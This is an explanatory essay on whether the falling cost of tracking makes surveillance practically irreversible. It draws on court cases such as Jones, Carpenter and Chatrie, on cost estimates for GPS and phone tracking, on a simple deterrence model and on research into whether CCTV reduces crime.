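# Whether the falling cost of tracking people and objects makes surveillance practically irreversible

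## What it means to call surveillance irreversible

Police who want to know where a suspect goes can send people to follow the suspect or ask a phone company where the suspect's phone is. Following someone in secret takes a team. Bankston and Soltani (2014), in *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance*, describe a method that investigators call a surveillance box. Five agents spread out around the target so that one of them has a clear path to follow whichever way the target walks, and they take over from one another for breaks. If the target drives, the box takes five cars, one for each direction on a city grid and one to move ahead when the target makes an unexpected turn. Agents have to stay on duty as long as the surveillance lasts. Locating the phone takes far less work, because the carrier can already tell where it is at any minute, often to within a city block, and an investigator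 only has to send a request and read the reply.

Tracking means recording the location or activity of a person or object over time. Surveillance is the systematic tracking of people, or of objects that reveal what people do, such as cars and phones, by a state, a company or a private person. For most of history it was slow and expensive, so few people were tracked. Now that it is cheap, some writers disagree about whether law can restore the earlier situation. The disagreement is hard to settle while "irreversible" stays vague, because a government may be able to undo some parts of a surveillance system but not others.

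### Sensing, storage and analysis

Tracking has three stages. A device senses something, a computer or a person stores the record, and someone or something analyzes the records to answer a question. A May 2019 bank robbery in Midlothian, Virginia, described in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), shows all three.

Location History, a Google service that more than 500 million people had switched on, did the sensing. About every two minutes it combined signals from Wi-Fi networks, Bluetooth beacons, cell sites and GPS to locate a phone to within about 20 meters. Google stored the results in one central repository. For the analysis, the police obtained a geofence warrant, a court order for data on every phone that was in a given area at a given time. The warrant covered a 150-meter radius around the credit union for the hour around the robbery. Google gave the police data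 on 19 unnamed users. Officers narrowed the list to nine, looked at two hours of those users' movements, and then asked for the identities of three, including Okello Chatrie.

The police applied for that warrant 25 days after the robbery, with no suspect. Five agents in a box cannot work this way, because they have to choose a target first and cannot find out where someone was before they started watching. In *The Internet Enabled Mass Surveillance. AI Will Enable Mass Spying* (2023), the security technologist Bruce Schneier points out that saved data lets investigators conduct surveillance "backward in time", even when they don't know whom they are after. The law professor Michael Froomkin writes in *The Death of Privacy?* that "Databases multiply the effects of sensors." He argues that a street camera a guard watches live intrudes on people much less than the same camera with an archive,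 and that the archive matters even more once someone can search it by who appears in it instead of by date and place.

Analysis stayed expensive the longest because someone had to listen to tapped calls and make sense of them. Schneier expected generative AI to remove that limit, since it can summarize and sort conversations in bulk. For vehicles, one company, Flock Safety, now covers all three stages. It sells license plate readers, camera systems that record passing vehicles' plates, times and places in a searchable database. According to The Flaw's *Surveillance Technologies*, Flock's network scans twenty billion vehicles a month, pools the records nationally, uses AI to find matches and sends alerts to officers within seconds.

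Intelligence agencies and companies track people too, not only police. Intelligence agencies often work from records that others collected. Ashkan Soltani, a former staff technologist at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), observed in MIT Technology Review's *Soaring Surveillance* (2013) that the National Security Agency did not bear the cost of collecting or storing the data it used, but filled out forms to demand access. Companies track people to sell to them, or to sell the records. Gravy Analytics and its subsidiary Venntel are data brokers, which buy, combine and sell records about people. They gather more than 17 billion signals a day from about a billion smartphones, according to an FTC complaint reported by The Record. Venntel's data reportedly feeds a commercial product precise enough to show who visited an abortion clinic.

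Private individuals also carry out surveillance. People who install a Ring doorbell camera join an app on which neighbors within five miles share videos, and *Surveillance deputies* (2023), by Sarah Brayne and her co-authors, notes that the state regularly seeks access to what such devices record. Froomkin warns against relying too much on the distinction between public and private watchers, because governments buy private data and private parties gain access to government files. A limit on only one kind of watcher may therefore change little, since police who lose their own source can turn to someone else's, a problem known as substitution.

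### Fixed and marginal cost

The fixed cost of a system is what its owner pays before tracking anybody. The marginal cost is the cost of tracking one more person, or one more hour, once the system exists. With invented numbers:

- A town pays $100,000 for cameras and a database (fixed), and each search for a car then takes $1 of an officer's time (marginal).
- If officers make 100 searches, each costs $1,001 in all; if they make 100,000, each costs $2.

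A surveillance box has a low fixed cost and a very high marginal cost. Phone tracking has a high fixed cost and a low marginal cost, and the police did not pay the fixed cost because carriers built their networks to carry calls. Bankston and Soltani count only marginal costs, leaving out equipment and the time someone later spends reviewing the data. This suits their question, which is what keeps police from tracking one more suspect. It also lets them observe that in mass tracking the cost per target approaches zero as the number of targets grows.

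Fixed costs also affect reversibility, and can make surveillance either harder or easier to stop. A town that has already paid for its cameras saves almost nothing by switching them off, so it has a reason to keep them. But cameras wear out and contracts expire, and each renewal gives the town another chance to stop.

### Four things that might be irreversible

People who call surveillance irreversible may be referring to technical knowledge, installed equipment, data already collected, or the laws and habits that develop around them. In practice, some of these can be reversed while others persist.

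Technical knowledge is the hardest part of surveillance to undo. Facebook shut down its face recognition system in 2021 and deleted more than a billion faceprints, the numerical signatures by which software recognizes a face. By January 2026 its parent company, Meta, had put core parts of a new system named NameTag into the app for its smart glasses, Digital Trends reported, citing an investigation by the magazine WIRED. Meta removed the code one day after WIRED revealed it, according to *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app* (Constantin, 2026). Meta still knew how to build face recognition after deleting the faceprints and removing the code. Knowledge is sometimes lost. If a firm keeps its matching method secret and goes bankrupt, the method may disappear even while stolen copies of the firm's records continue to circulate, but face recognition is too widely understood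 to be lost this way.

People can stop doing something they still know how to do, so permanent knowledge of surveillance techniques doesn't by itself make surveillance irreversible. Chemists still know how to make leaded petrol, but no country sells it for cars any more. This comparison makes surveillance look somewhat easier to reverse than it is, because a refinery is easy to find and inspect, while a camera can be smaller than a sugar cube.

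A government can remove a surveillance system's equipment, data and legal basis together. In February 2011 the British government destroyed its National Identity Register, the database behind its ID cards, which it had designed to store personal information and fingerprints for millions of people. The Home Office's *ID card database destroyed* reports that contractors wiped and shredded about 500 hard disks and 100 backup tapes. Parliament had passed an act the year before to end the scheme, and the cards had stopped being valid that January. The ministerial statement *Cancellation of the ID card scheme* puts the cost of decommissioning the systems and destroying the data at about £375,000 before final invoices. The cost was low partly because the scheme ended early, when the register held the details of only 15,000 people. The register also listed identities and did not record movements,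 so it is at best suggestive evidence about tracking.

Data can survive a government deletion order if someone has already stolen a copy, because the regulator cannot make the thief erase it. In January 2025, the FTC finalized an order that bars Gravy Analytics and Venntel from selling, sharing or using sensitive location data, with narrow exceptions for national security and policing, and requires both firms to delete historic location data (FTC, 2025). According to the law firm Hunton, news of a breach at Gravy Analytics had come out days earlier. A hacker was threatening to publish the stolen records, which the hacker said showed people's precise movements, and TechRadar reported that the privacy of millions was at risk.

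Canadian privacy regulators got Clearview AI to stop offering its face search engine in Canada, but not to stop collecting Canadians' faces or delete the ones it had. Clearview rejected those two recommendations as unjustified and, in any case, impossible to carry out, Canadian Lawyer reports. The company has an obvious interest in calling them impossible, but the difficulty is probably real, because a photograph found online rarely shows where the person in it lives.

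In July 2025 Google began storing Location History on users' own devices instead of its servers, and it told the Supreme Court that it could therefore no longer answer geofence warrants for those records. This removed the central store, and with it the easiest way to search everybody at once. The reversal is real, but it may not last, because phones still sense their location and engineers still know how to build a central store, so Google could presumably change back with little effort.

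Laws and habits can become difficult to change without anyone deciding that they should. In *How Online Privacy Is Like Fishing*, on the blog Schneier on Security, Schneier and Barath Raghavan borrow an idea from the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly. He noticed that each generation of researchers measured the decline of fish stocks against the level at the start of its own careers, so each loss looked modest even though the total was devastating. Schneier and Raghavan think people judge privacy in the same way, by what was normal when they were young. In the United States, constitutional protection against searches depends partly on what expectation of privacy counts as reasonable, so courts may protect less privacy if people come to expect less.

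Courts do not have to accept a surveillance practice because it has become common. Google received its first geofence warrant in 2016, 982 in 2018, and more than 11,000 in 2020. Yet in 2026 the Supreme Court held in *Chatrie* that people have a reasonable expectation of privacy in their phones' location records, so obtaining them is a search under the Constitution, even when the records cover a short period. It left open whether the warrant in that case was valid. The ruling changed the conditions under which police may obtain the records, but not anyone's ability to track phones.

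### Practical irreversibility

Surveillance is practically irreversible if no policy a government could realistically adopt would bring tracking back below an earlier level and keep it there. This is the claim that matters most for policy, and none of the four amounts to it. It concerns how much tracking goes on, so it can be false even if knowledge is permanent and some old data cannot be taken back. It could also be true of one kind of tracking and false of another.

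The claim that surveillance cannot realistically be reversed depends heavily on the word "realistically". A government could end phone tracking by banning phones, but no one thinks this refutes the claim. Froomkin asks whether informational privacy can be protected "at a bearable cost". That is about the right standard, but it lets a pessimist dismiss every successful policy as a special case. It is fairer to count a limit as realistic wherever a government has adopted it and lived with it.

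Evidence against practical irreversibility would be a place where a government restricted some kind of tracking, and the amount fell below its earlier level and was still below it years later, after new officials had come in and the equipment had become cheaper. The amount here means how many people are tracked and how closely. The number of cameras is a poor substitute, since a city can take down half of them and learn more from the rest. Police and companies must also not have found the same information elsewhere, and outsiders need some way to check. In *The Challenge of an Open Society* (1998), the science fiction writer David Brin imagines a city whose residents believe official statements that the street cameras are gone, when the authorities have only made them smaller.

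By this standard, the British register is a weak counterexample because there was so little to reverse, and Google's change is not a counterexample because a company made it, not a government. A series of bans that governments repealed or watchers evaded would be evidence that surveillance is irreversible.

Brin argues that no number of laws will remove the new tools, and that citizens can only choose who gets to use them. Soltani argues that lawmakers can and should write new limits to replace structural protection, the privacy people had only because watching them was difficult or expensive.

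## The case that law cannot hold back cheap tracking

At the end of 1997 a camera hidden in a clock radio still cost about $400, but Brin thought it was already too late to stop such devices. "The djinn cannot be crammed back into its bottle," he wrote of cameras and databases alike. An American admiral expected the military to have palm-sized surveillance drones within a few years, and Brin predicted that no law would keep civilian versions out of cities for long. Under a ban, he argued, the rich, the powerful and the authorities would still own them "whether legally or surreptitiously", while ordinary people would lose the devices and be watched by people they could not see. He cited the novelist Robert Heinlein's idea that in the long run privacy laws may only "make the bugs smaller". He would therefore rather let citizens use the cameras too than try to get rid of them.

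Scott McNealy, who ran the computer company Sun Microsystems, put it more bluntly: "You have zero privacy. Get over it." The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Enlightened surveillance?* (2013), a post on a practical ethics blog, similarly describes surveillance as the likely loss of liberty that seemed hardest to resist. It argues that people should therefore stop accepting surveillance grudgingly and demand that society get as much good out of it as possible.

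Froomkin, writing in 2000, found the case for despair disturbingly strong, though he finally rejected it. He asked whether law can protect privacy without sacrificing too much else that people value. This differs from Brin's question, because a law might work and still sacrifice too much. In the United States, one of the things at risk is free speech. The First Amendment protects people who gather and repeat truthful information, so a general ban on filming in public would almost certainly fail in court. It is less of an obstacle to limits on police tracking, because a legislature that restricts its own police is not restricting anyone's speech.

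Froomkin also doubted laws that let people decide whether to give up their data, because he thought consumers suffer from "privacy myopia". Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a shopper values the privacy of one purchase record at one cent. A data broker will pay $50 for a profile built from 1,000 such records, or five cents each. If the shop offers her two cents in loyalty points per record, she will always accept. After 1,000 purchases she has received $20 for a profile that she might not have sold for $200. Giving her legal ownership of the data would change little, because she would sign it away in the standard form. Europeans with strong data protection rights did just that, and some countries responded by forbidding people to sign away certain kinds of data, such as their religion or political opinions.

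### The argument in six steps

The pessimists rarely set out their reasoning in order. Put together from Brin, Froomkin and others, it runs roughly like this:

1. Costs fall. Brin reported that the price of a disguised camera had dropped from $2,500 to $399.
2. Watchers multiply, because a cheaper device is worth buying for people with weaker reasons to watch. One firm in Orange County, California, was selling 500 to 1,000 disguised cameras a month, largely to parents who wanted to check on their babysitters.
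3. Devices shrink and become hard to detect. Froomkin described a Pentagon-funded project called smart dust, which aimed to put a sensor and a transmitter into one cubic millimeter, small enough to float on a breeze. The prototype was seven millimeters long and did not work properly.
4. Bans bind the honest. People who respect the law give up their devices, and everyone else keeps them.
5. Rivals who adopt gain an advantage, so those who hold back come under pressure to join in. A filing in one lawsuit valued the user information that Yahoo had collected at $4 billion, and few competitors would leave that much money alone.
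6. People get used to it, and stop asking for laws.

If all six hold, surveillance is practically irreversible.

Falling costs and growing numbers of watchers describe a market, and alone they don't show what a law could do to it. The steps about small devices and dishonest users are claims about enforcement. The step about habit concerns whether anyone will want to enforce a limit.

Privacy law scholars argue that people get used to surveillance through "privacy nicks", losses of privacy too small to alarm anyone, such as a neighbor's new doorbell camera. Clearview AI's search engine for billions of faces, by contrast, is a sudden loss that people notice at once. American law reacts mainly to sudden losses because it focuses on serious, immediate harm, and one more doorbell camera harms nobody in particular. But each small loss makes the next one seem normal, which lowers the expectations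 of privacy that constitutional protection partly depends on.

*Kyllo v. United States* (2001) shows how that protection could weaken. Police had pointed a heat sensor at a house to find out whether someone was growing marijuana inside. The Supreme Court held that this was a search, partly because the sensor was not "in general public use". Justice John Paul Stevens objected that such protection would fade as the sensors spread, even as the threat to privacy grew.

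How far people get used to surveillance is less certain. In 2011 *It's the end of the world as we know it*, a post on the economics blog TheMoneyIllusion, cited a news report that more than 250 cameras in Washington, D.C., and its suburbs were scanning license plates and that the police had begun storing the data with virtually no public debate. The blogger was struck that no one seemed to care. Fifteen years later people evidently do care about plate readers, since the Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, complains that the industry's defenders dismiss public concern as paranoia. The privacy scholars concede that psychologists have yet to run the long studies that would show whether living under surveillance makes people approve of it.

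They still think law can limit tracking, and they want legislators to ban the most dangerous tools outright, because a ban applies however much tracking people have come to expect. Courts can also protect privacy after people get used to being tracked, as the Supreme Court did in *Chatrie*. If the theory is right, it is mostly a reason to legislate early.

### Price, penalty and the chance of being caught

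In *One Cam Net To Rule Them All?*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson expects dense networks of cameras and microphones to become very cheap. Which networks exist will then depend on who has permission to run them rather than on price, and permission matters only as far as someone can enforce it. The pessimists' case therefore depends on a question Hanson asks: "how easy is it to detect and punish violations?"

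A small model makes the point exact. Suppose that a government bans some device and fines anyone it catches using it. A watcher who cares only about money installs the device if

benefit > price + (chance of being caught × fine).

The numbers below are illustrative, except for the two camera prices that Brin reported. Suppose a watcher gains $500 from tracking someone, the device costs $100 and the fine is $10,000. If the chance of being caught is 1%, the expected penalty is $100 and the total cost is $200, so the watcher goes ahead. If the chance is 10%, the expected penalty is $1,000, and the watcher gives up even if the device is free.

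The same formula gives the lowest chance of being caught that will deter this watcher at each price:

| Price of the device | Chance of being caught that deters |
|---|---|
| $2,500 | none needed |
| $399 | about 1% |
| $100 | 4% |
| $0 | 5% |

When a tracking device costs $2,500, the price alone deters its use and no law is needed, which is a form of structural protection. Once the price drops below the benefit of tracking, the law has to make up the difference, but that difference can't exceed the benefit itself. Deterring the use of a free device takes a 5% chance of being caught, only slightly more than for a device that costs $100. A falling price therefore doesn't defeat the law by itself. The pessimists' case also requires that detection fail or that the penalty be too small.

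The government can make up for poor detection with a larger fine, up to a point. At a 1% chance of being caught, a $40,000 fine would deter the watcher in the example. But raising a fine beyond what someone can pay adds no deterrence, and people are bad at weighing small chances.

Cheaper tracking can still weaken the law indirectly, by increasing the number of people an agency has to check. Suppose an agency can investigate 1,000 watchers a year and always finds any violation. If there are 10,000 watchers, each faces a 10% chance of being caught, which at a price of $100 gives them all reason to stop. If there are 100,000, the chance falls to 1% and they all have reason to continue. The agency keeps the practice rare when there are fewer than 25,000 watchers, but above that number the same budget and fine achieve almost nothing.

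This seems to me the best version of the pessimists' argument, though they don't make it. It implies that a government can lose control of a practice merely by acting late. It also implies that the government could regain control by hiring enough inspectors to push the number below 25,000, and could then return to its original budget. A belief that surveillance is inevitable could even make itself true, if it persuaded a government not to hire any inspectors.

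Real watchers also differ in how much they gain, so a law that deters only those with little to gain still reduces tracking. Froomkin likewise argues that American law has not ended illegal eavesdropping on phone calls, but that there would be far more eavesdropping if it were legal and every hobby shop sold the equipment.

### Who can avoid detection

Detection fails most clearly when one person hides one camera in one room. The person on film has the strongest reason to look for the camera but usually doesn't know it exists. Pocket camera detectors were on sale by 2000, but few people carry one. An agency would do better to watch the sellers, since a firm that ships hundreds of disguised cameras a month has to advertise them. American federal law already makes it a crime to manufacture, sell or advertise devices for secretly intercepting communications. A similar ban would work less well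 for cameras, because they have so many innocent uses. Froomkin adds that controls on a technology work best while it is new, which is also when the fewest people know enough about it to demand them.

Following someone across a city takes many hidden cameras and a way to share what they record, and sharing makes the cameras easier to find. On Overcoming Bias, Hanson imagines a community that pools its cameras and microphones on a website where anyone can pick a place and see what is happening there. Officials who object can use the same website to work out from the pictures where the cameras are. The community could delay the broadcast until it has moved the cameras, switch the network on only for special events, or process the recordings to disguise where they came from. Hanson thinks each of these would make the network less useful and more expensive to run.

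He sees no such weakness in a government's own network, because anyone who sabotages the cameras is likely to appear on them. But people who dislike a police network usually have ways to oppose it other than sabotage. A police department's license plate readers stand on poles beside public roads, and its contract with the vendor is normally a public document, so the chance of detecting the surveillance is close to 100%. The fine in the model is missing, however, because the government that would impose it bought the cameras. A city council can cancel the contract, but whether it does depends on politics rather than the size of the devices.

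Wiretapping shows that law can bind the police when someone has a reason to enforce it. Froomkin attributes this to the rule that judges throw out evidence from illegal taps. Defendants have a strong incentive to expose such taps, so enforcement doesn't depend on the state inspecting itself. In the model, the rule lowers the benefit of an illegal tap because no jury will hear the recording. Drug laws lack such an enforcer because neither the buyer nor the seller wants to complain. Tracking falls somewhere in between. Its targets would often complain if they knew about it, and a defendant may find out at trial, but most people whose movements are recorded in a database never become defendants.

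The example is weaker than it first appears. American courts authorized 1,329 wiretaps in 1998, very few compared with the number of phone calls, but Froomkin doubts that judges were the main reason, since they reportedly refused almost no requests. Taps cost more than $57,000 each on average, mostly to pay people to listen to them, and he expected the number to rise quickly once that cost came down. By his account, expense protected people at least as much as the law did. But the law did affect what police could lawfully do with cheap equipment, which is what matters for Brin's claim.

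Secret tracking by the state is harder to assess, because the public learns only about the systems that are exposed and cannot know how many remain hidden. In 1997 a Swiss newspaper revealed that the national phone company had been storing the movements of about a million mobile phone users for more than six months, to within a few hundred meters, and that the police were using the records. The episode supports Brin in that the public did not know about the tracking. It also shows that a system covering a million people is difficult to hide, since many employees must know about it.

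Large companies are caught mishandling personal data fairly often. Around 1999 it emerged that RealJukebox, a music program with 13 million copies in circulation, sent its maker, RealNetworks, an identifying number each time someone used it. RealNetworks could have linked these numbers to its customer registrations and profiled what each person listened to. Shortly before, the FTC had accused the web host GeoCities of passing its members' personal details to marketers after promising not to. GeoCities denied the charge but settled.

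In both cases the penalties were slight. TRUSTe, a private body that certified websites' privacy policies, let both companies keep its seal. It had little reason to be strict, since the companies it certified paid its fees. Customers sued RealNetworks, but one group asked only for the $30 that some of them had paid for the program. Froomkin suggests that the law should set a small sum in damages for each person whose data a company misuses. Lawyers would then have a reason to look for violations, because $30 each for a million users comes to $30 million. A fixed fine of $10,000 would deter the watcher in the model, but it would not deter a company with millions to gain, even if the government caught it every time. Regulators must also be able to penalize the company, and Canada's could not penalize Clearview AI.

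Brin's greatest fear was that the powerful would evade the law. They do seem to evade it, but mostly because they go unpunished and only sometimes because they go undetected. The watchers that regulators cannot find are more likely to be jealous husbands or landlords. This weakens the argument that shrinking devices make large-scale tracking unstoppable, but it does little to help the wives and tenants being tracked.

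### Brin's forecast and the record on crime

Brin's chapter opens in two imaginary cities "ten or twenty years from now", which would put them between about 2008 and 2018. Both have tiny cameras on every lamp post and almost no street crime. He based the forecast on British towns. King's Lynn, in the east of England, had installed sixty remote-controlled cameras, and Brin reported that crime in and around the areas they covered fell to one seventieth of its former level. He also reported a 68% drop in crime across Glasgow. He wrote that no one denied these benefits.

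Whether surveillance is inevitable depends partly on how much good it does. Voters will probably not accept a ban on cameras that nearly abolish street crime, because their town would have much more crime without them. A ban is much easier to accept if cameras prevent only a little crime in a few places.

Researchers have since compared places that got cameras with similar places that did not, and found much smaller effects. The College of Policing's *Closed-circuit television (CCTV)* (2015, updated 2021), a guide from the professional body for police in England and Wales, relies mainly on a 2019 review of 76 studies. Crime was 13% lower overall with cameras than without, and 37% lower in car parks. But the 33 studies of town and city centers, the setting closest to Brin's lamp posts, showed no statistically significant effect, and cameras had no significant effect on violent crime. An earlier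 review of 41 studies, *Public Area CCTV and Crime Prevention* (Welsh and Farrington, 2009), found a 16% fall that came largely from car parks, where crime halved.

Gill and Spriggs found even less effect when they evaluated British camera projects in 2005. According to *Surveillance cameras and crime*, recorded crime fell in six of the projects, but only two of the falls were statistically significant, and something other than the cameras may explain one of those. Surveys asking residents whether they had been victims of crime showed no significant change.

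The fall of almost 99% in King's Lynn is so far from typical that Brin should not have based a forecast on it, though an average can't rule out an exceptional result there. Towns tend to install cameras where crime has recently been bad, and some of that crime would have subsided anyway, which is why the later studies needed comparison areas.

The reviews bear on two other steps in the pessimists' argument. The first is that cameras push criminals into the next town, which then has to buy cameras too, so adoption spreads from town to town. Only six of the 50 studies that looked for this kind of displacement found evidence of it. A town without cameras therefore doesn't seem to suffer much from its neighbor's, although the pressure on competing companies may be real. The second step is cost. In these studies the useful part of the system was human attention, which was not cheap. Schemes in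 which somebody actively watched the footage cut crime by 15%, while schemes without active monitoring had no significant effect. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, which publishes guides for police, lists a 2020 analysis that found the biggest reductions where security staff ran the cameras.

Brin was right that cameras would spread, however, although they have not done most of what he expected of them. McMaster Optimal Aging Portal's *CCTV surveillance found to be a key tool in crime prevention*, a digest of the 2019 review, reports that 49% of American police departments use them, and 87% of those in jurisdictions of at least 250,000 people. Froomkin attributes their spread to fear. People feel safer on camera, whether or not they are, and British polls found that a large majority approved of the cameras for that reason. Police also want footage for solving crimes, a use that the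 College of Policing's guide does not assess. Brin reported that police in Newcastle had used tapes to identify more than 1,500 offenders, all but seven of whom pleaded guilty. A town that gave up its cameras today would probably miss this help in solving crimes more than any protection from street crime.

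## The case that law can replace the cost that technology removed

Brin and Froomkin ask whether a law can stop people from using cheap tracking devices. The legal scholar Harry Surden focused on what had stopped them when tracking was expensive, which was usually not a law. In *Structural Rights in Privacy*, Surden (2007) argued that privacy depends heavily on structural constraints, which are physical or technological barriers that make some conduct difficult. A fence is an explicit constraint because its owner built it to keep people out. Other constraints are latent, meaning they protect people although nobody designed them to. For example, following a stranger around a city for a month is exhausting, and that protected strangers for centuries.

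Surden treated these barriers as costs, and he thought that a cost high enough to deter nearly everybody works much like a legal right. He called it a structural right. Such a right is fragile because a cheaper method of surveillance can remove it without any legislature repealing it, and people may lose it before anyone has debated whether they should. Surden advised lawmakers to watch for these losses and replace the lost physical costs with legal ones. For him, a falling price is the reason to pass a law. The pessimists take it as a reason to expect the law to fail, and both could be right.

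The law professor Orin Kerr thinks American judges have long done something like what Surden recommends, through the Fourth Amendment to the U.S. Constitution, which forbids unreasonable searches. Police usually need a warrant from a judge to use a technique that courts classify as a search. According to Kerr (2011), in *An Equilibrium-Adjustment Theory of the Fourth Amendment*, judges tighten the rules when new technology makes evidence much easier to get, and loosen them when it makes evidence much harder to get. For instance, cars let smugglers drive evidence away before police could find a judge, so the Supreme Court allowed police to search cars without a warrant. In each case judges aim to give the police about as much power as they had before the change. Their baseline can be any time before the new technology, and need not be 1791, when the amendment took effect.

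Slobogin (2011), in *An Original Take on Originalism*, objected that the theory does not easily explain many of the Supreme Court's decisions and gives no help with the hardest ones. Kerr restated the theory in *Defending Equilibrium-Adjustment*, but the objection has some force, because he offered no unit for measuring the balance between police and public. If a judge can't say how much power the police have gained, almost any ruling can be described as restoring the balance. Money is an obvious candidate, and one of the justices had come close to proposing it.

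### Practical protection in *Jones*

In *United States v. Jones* (2012), police attached a GPS device to a suspect's car and recorded its movements on public roads for 28 days. All nine justices agreed that this was a search, but for different reasons. Five of them, in an opinion by Antonin Scalia, relied on the physical act of attaching the device to someone else's property. That reasoning does not protect a person whom police track through a phone, since nobody has to touch the phone.

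Samuel Alito, writing for four justices, thought the tracking itself was the problem. Before computers, he wrote, "the greatest protections of privacy were neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical." Watching a car continuously for four weeks would have taken a large team, several vehicles and perhaps an aircraft. Only an unusually important case could have justified the expense, so people could reasonably expect the police not to do it. Sonia Sotomayor, who also joined Scalia's opinion, agreed with Alito about long-term tracking, so five justices supported the idea.

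Alito accepted short-term tracking on public streets. He wrote that "the line was surely crossed before the 4-week mark" but didn't say exactly when. His opinion depends on a claim about cost but contains no figures, and the law professor Stephen Henderson called it "an empirical opinion without any empirics."

### What 28 days of tracking cost

Bankston and Soltani published the figures two years later, in a paper whose title borrows Alito's constable. Soltani recalls in *The Cost of Surveillance* that the idea came from a congressional hearing, where Representative Trey Gowdy asked how GPS tracking differs from following someone on the street. Bankston and Soltani answered by listing what each method costs.

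The cost estimates are modeled on *Jones*, with federal agents secretly and continuously following a car through a city and its suburbs. An FBI agent of average experience cost about $131,000 a year in pay and benefits, or about $50 an hour over 2,600 working hours. Running a car cost $5 an hour, assuming the suspect drove a quarter of the time. Five cars with one agent each therefore cost $275 an hour, or $184,800 over 28 days (672 hours). Attaching and removing a beeper or a GPS device took two agents two hours, or $200. The phone companies' fees date from 2009.

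| Method | What police pay for | Cost of 28 days |
|---|---|---|
| Five cars | 5 agents, 5 cars | $184,800 |
| Radio beeper, which agents follow from a car | 2 agents, 1 car, $200 to attach and remove | $70,760 |
| Phone-tower simulator | 2 agents, 1 car | $70,560 |
| GPS device | $200 to attach and remove, $40 service fee | $240 |
| Phone tracking through Sprint | the carrier's fee | $30 |

Tracking with five cars cost 2.6 times as much as with a beeper, 770 times as much as with GPS and 6,160 times as much as with Sprint's service. The beeper cost about 295 times as much as GPS. The cost drops sharply once agents no longer have to stay on duty. A beeper cuts the team from five agents to two, but both must stay in a car, while a GPS device needs four hours of labor however long the tracking lasts.

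Bankston and Soltani derive a rule of thumb from these ratios that courts should treat the use of a new technique as a search if it costs a tenth or less of what the same surveillance cost without it. In *United States v. Knotts* (1983), the Supreme Court held that police did not conduct a search when they used a beeper to help them follow a car. The beeper cut the cost of tracking by much less than a factor of ten, and GPS cuts it by much more. The rule fits the cases that inspired it, but two cases are little evidence for a general rule.

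### Testing the ten-times rule

Bankston and Soltani admit that their tenfold threshold is somewhat arbitrary. For month-long tracking the exact number hardly matters, because the techniques fall into two widely separated groups. The beeper and the phone-tower simulator are less than three times cheaper than five cars, while even the most expensive phone tracking, T-Mobile's at $2,800 for 28 days, is 25 times cheaper than a beeper. Any threshold from 3 to 25 would sort them the same way.

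It matters a good deal for short periods. GPS costs $240 whether the device stays on the car for a day or a month, while a beeper tail of T hours costs 105T + 200 dollars. The beeper becomes ten times as expensive when

105T + 200 = 2,400,

which is after about 21 hours. On these figures police could track a car by GPS for most of a day without conducting a search. Alito might not have minded, but the same arithmetic gives strange results for phones. A two-hour beeper tail costs $410. Sprint charged $30 a month, T-Mobile $100 a day, and AT&T $100 to start plus $25 a day. If police paid these minimum fees for two hours, the rule would protect Sprint's customers and nobody else's. Bankston and Soltani conclude that phone tracking needs protection for any length of surveillance, but the shortest period they calculate is a day. A constitutional right should not depend on a phone company's price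 list.

The result also depends on what a court compares the new technique with. Bankston and Soltani compare it with the previous generation of technology. Sprint's service is only eight times cheaper than GPS, so it would not trigger the rule if GPS were the baseline. They avoid this by putting GPS and phone tracking in the same generation. But if tracking became five times cheaper in each of three future generations, it would end up 125 times cheaper without ever triggering the rule. *Privacy Nicks* (2024) warns about this pattern, in which lawmakers respond to large intrusions but allow small ones, which tend to reduce the cost of surveillance less. A court could avoid the problem by always comparing a new technique with the last one that police may use without a warrant.

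Leaving out the costs of equipment and review changes little for GPS. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that police threw away a $1,000 tracker after every case and paid an agent for 40 hours to study the data. A month of GPS tracking would then cost $3,240, and beeper tracking would still cost 22 times as much. The agent would have to study the data for about 117 hours to bring the ratio down to ten. The omission matters more for searching old recordings. Software that made them a hundred times cheaper to search would not trigger the rule, because collecting them would cost the same as before.

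The phone-tower simulator, often called a Stingray, is the hardest case. It imitates a phone company's tower to locate nearby phones, and it costs $105 an hour because two agents have to drive it around after the suspect. That is only 2.6 times cheaper than following the suspect with five cars, so under the rule its use is not a search. Bankston and Soltani accept this, but add that using it to locate a phone inside a private place can still be a search, as the Supreme Court held for a beeper in 1984. I think they accept the result too readily. The simulator collects data from other people's phones as well as the suspect's. If it picks up 100 phones, it costs about $1 an hour for each, some 260 times cheaper than following each owner with five cars. Bankston and Soltani make the same point about mass tracking in general, but they calculate the simulator's cost as though it had a single target.

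A more basic objection is that the rule punishes the police for being efficient. In *Knotts* the Supreme Court declined to equate efficient policing with unconstitutional policing. Bankston and Soltani reply that they welcome better police work but not a radical increase in police power without new limits. They could add that police may still use the GPS device, and keep nearly all the savings, if they persuade a judge that they have good reason to track a particular person. The rule does hinder investigators early in a case, when a cheap way to check a hunch would help them most and they don't yet have enough evidence for a warrant.

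Kerr disliked the *Jones* concurrences, although they look like applications of his own theory. He complained that nobody had explained coherently how to apply them to other techniques. He also thought it unwise to base constitutional law on what people expect the police to do, because some people guess that intrusions are common, others guess that they are rare, and "exceedingly few will know the truth." The ten-times rule largely answers the second complaint, because a court can check what a technique costs without asking what anyone expects. The odd results for short periods and simulators suggest that the first complaint still stands.

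### From seven days of records to two hours

The Supreme Court has accepted Alito's premise that the expense of following people once protected their privacy, but it has not adopted the ten-times rule. It has extended protection without comparing the costs of tracking methods.

The Court first had to deal with the third-party doctrine, under which people have no reasonable expectation of privacy in information they give to someone else. It had applied the doctrine to bank records in 1976 and to dialed phone numbers in 1979, reasoning that people who give information to a company take the risk that it will reach the police. Because almost all cheap tracking runs through companies, the doctrine, applied strictly, would have limited Alito's idea to little more than GPS devices on cars.

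In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), police investigating a string of Radio Shack robberies had ordered a wireless carrier, without a warrant, to hand over seven days of a suspect's cell-site records, which show where a phone connected to the network. The records logged him an average of 101 times a day, each time to within an area of one-eighth of a square mile to four square miles. The Court held that obtaining them was a search. It quoted Alito's point that long surveillance had once been too difficult and costly to happen often, and added that police could now reconstruct anyone's past movements "with just the click of a button." It refused to apply the third-party doctrine because location records reveal far more than bank records and phone users can hardly avoid creating them. It left open whether police could get less than seven days of records without a warrant.

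Kerr saw *Carpenter* and a 2014 ruling that police need a warrant to search an arrested person's phone as vindicating his theory of equilibrium adjustment. Stanford Law School's *A Path Forward for the Fourth Amendment* quotes his claim that equilibrium adjustment "is now the Supreme Court's adopted methodology".

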